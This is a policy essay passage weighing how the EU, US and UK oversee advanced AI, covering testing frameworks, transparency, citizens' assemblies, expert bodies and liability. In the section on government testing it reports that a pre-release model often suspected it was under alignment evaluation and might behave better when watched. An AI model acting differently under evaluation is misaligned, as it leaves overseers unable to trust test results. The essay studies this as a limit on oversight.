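The AI Act has a strong formal claim to public consent. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the member states approved it two months later. But Scharpf argued long before the Act that the EU has a weaker claim to input legitimacy than its member states do. In the 47-country survey, few people anywhere in the EU knew of a law on AI that applied to them, and voters cannot reward or punish politicians for a law they do not know about.

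Some of the most important choices are also made outside parliament. In May 2023, according to Laux, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for AI, including standards on human oversight. This work requires expertise, but it can involve partly political judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Laux and colleagues criticised the draft Act for leaving many of these judgements to developers, and the final Act still lets many developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

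The Act's procedures are its greatest strength. The rules and maximum fines are public, and companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. After criticism that the draft gave individuals no right to complain, legislators let people complain to a national authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision that a high-risk system helped to make. The weakness is that the Commission's AI Office gets much of its information about the most advanced models from their developers and has to keep a good deal of it confidential.

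The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Europeans may be crediting the AI Act with things it does not do, such as approving chatbots before release.

### The American framework for early access

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. If companies took part freely, the framework would need little legitimacy in Scharpf's sense, because they would not be acting against their will.

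Government oversight of AI now looks less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers lost access to them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

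The framework's claim to public consent rests mainly on Trump's election as president. That is a real mandate, but it is weaker than the one Scharpf describes for independent agencies, because Congress has not set the framework's purpose or limits. The Fox News poll also suggests that few voters want this arrangement, since Congress was a far more popular choice of overseer than the president. Because confidence in the government's handling of AI depends partly on which party holds the White House, a framework that belongs to one president could lose much of its support under the next.

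The US has the weakest procedures of the three regimes. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of how the framework works. Some secrecy is justified, since testers who discover how to make a model help with a cyberattack should not publish the method. But that does not justify hiding who carries out the tests, what would lead the government to delay a model, or how a company can appeal.

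The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the framework has stopped something dangerous or delayed useful models for no benefit. An official who favoured one company over another would be hard to catch. Americans who distrust the framework could be wrong, but the government has given them little evidence to correct their opinion.

### Testing by government institutes

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes some of its research. The government set it up to work with developers by agreement, without the powers of a licensing authority. It therefore depends less on a public duty to obey than on a reputation for competence. Since people in many countries trust researchers more than governments or companies, an institute of scientists may win trust more easily than a ministry would.

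However, the institute's dependence on developers is a weakness. If a company can refuse access, the institute has a reason to avoid offending it, much as an auditor has a reason to please a paying client. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, but voters have no direct say in which dangers it tests for and may not know which results it leaves unpublished.

The tests have also become harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. The institute gave readers a reason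 to doubt its tests by publishing the figure, as a body that wanted calibrated trust would.

A company could still advertise that the government had tested its model, and some customers would take that as government approval. The institute could reduce this risk by stating plainly what it tested, what it found, and what it did not examine. For example, testing whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons would not show whether its advice on insulin is safe.

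### Publishing test results

Publishing results could best support calibrated trust if each result concerned a task that people care about. Healey and colleagues, for example, compared how often each chatbot left out the insulin warning. A diabetes nurse could understand that result and warn parents, a journalist could compare the products, and a developer could see what to fix. A statement that a model had met a safety standard would be much less useful to all of them.

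The evidence that openness raises trust is mixed. In one study that Laux and colleagues review, an algorithm's transparency did little to change people's trust in it. Maggetti describes an experiment in which too much detail about how an AI system worked confused the public. These findings count against publishing such details only if the purpose is to make people trust AI. They suggest that ordinary users will get little from technical reports, and that professionals will have to explain them. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, a minority of well-informed users can be enough to keep a regulator honest.

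### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make recommendations. It could give the public a say on choices that experts cannot settle by testing. For instance, a chatbot that never suggested an insulin dose would avoid some dangerous mistakes, but it would also leave parents of children with diabetes without help at night. Deciding how often the chatbot may be wrong before it should refuse to answer involves values as well as medicine.

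Most of the evidence concerns consultation in general. In the experiment Maggetti describes, people approved more of policy decisions made with the help of AI when the government had also consulted citizens. But Laux and colleagues cite British research suggesting that public engagement can lower trust if it dwells on many hypothetical risks. The researcher thought engagement was better suited to finding out what people value than to winning them over to a technology.

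Members of a citizens' assembly become less like the public they represent, because they spend days learning about a subject most people ignore. Someone who has never heard of the assembly has no obvious reason to accept its conclusions. Its recommendations would carry more weight if a parliament had to answer them publicly, because elected politicians would then take responsibility for the decision. A government that consulted people only to gain their approval, and ignored what they said, would be manufacturing legitimacy, much as others manufacture trust.

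### Independent expert bodies

Independent experts already have the public's confidence. They were the most popular choice in Navigator's poll on who should regulate AI. In an older American survey that Laux and colleagues describe, people trusted university researchers most to develop and manage AI. The same review includes a study in which people trusted an algorithm from a prestigious university more than one from a private company.

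That confidence might not last once the experts start regulating. Experts who block a popular product make enemies, and the public may begin to see them as no different from other officials. They also need someone to pay them. Laux suggests that competition between overseers might improve their technical skill. But if developers choose and pay the assessors, the assessors could compete by being lenient. Competition is more likely to help if a public body assigns the assessors and pays them from a levy on all developers. Rotating assessors periodically would add a safeguard, though some experience would be lost.

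### Liability

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, works without anyone's trust. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them even when its users never check an answer or read a test result. If users never check, Bashir and colleagues' model implies that compensation plus any fines must exceed what the company saves by neglecting safety.

The EU has only partly taken this approach. Laux wrote in 2023 that two Commission proposals would be important for holding people responsible when AI oversight fails. The Commission has since withdrawn one, the AI Liability Directive. The other, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024 and is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one too difficult to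 prove.

A family injured by bad advice could still struggle to hold the company liable. Laux noted that the abandoned proposal seemed not to apply where a human overseer stood between the AI's output and the harm. A father who reads a dose on a screen and then injects it is in a similar position, and a company might argue under other laws that the decision was his. A jury might also put part of the blame on him, as some jurors did with users and victims in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Courts have yet to settle when a wrong answer makes a chatbot a defective product.

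Liability also works best for harm that people notice and can trace to its cause. It might make a developer fix advice that puts children in hospital, but not advice that leaves thousands of people slightly worse off without their knowing. Regulators would have to find such mistakes by testing.
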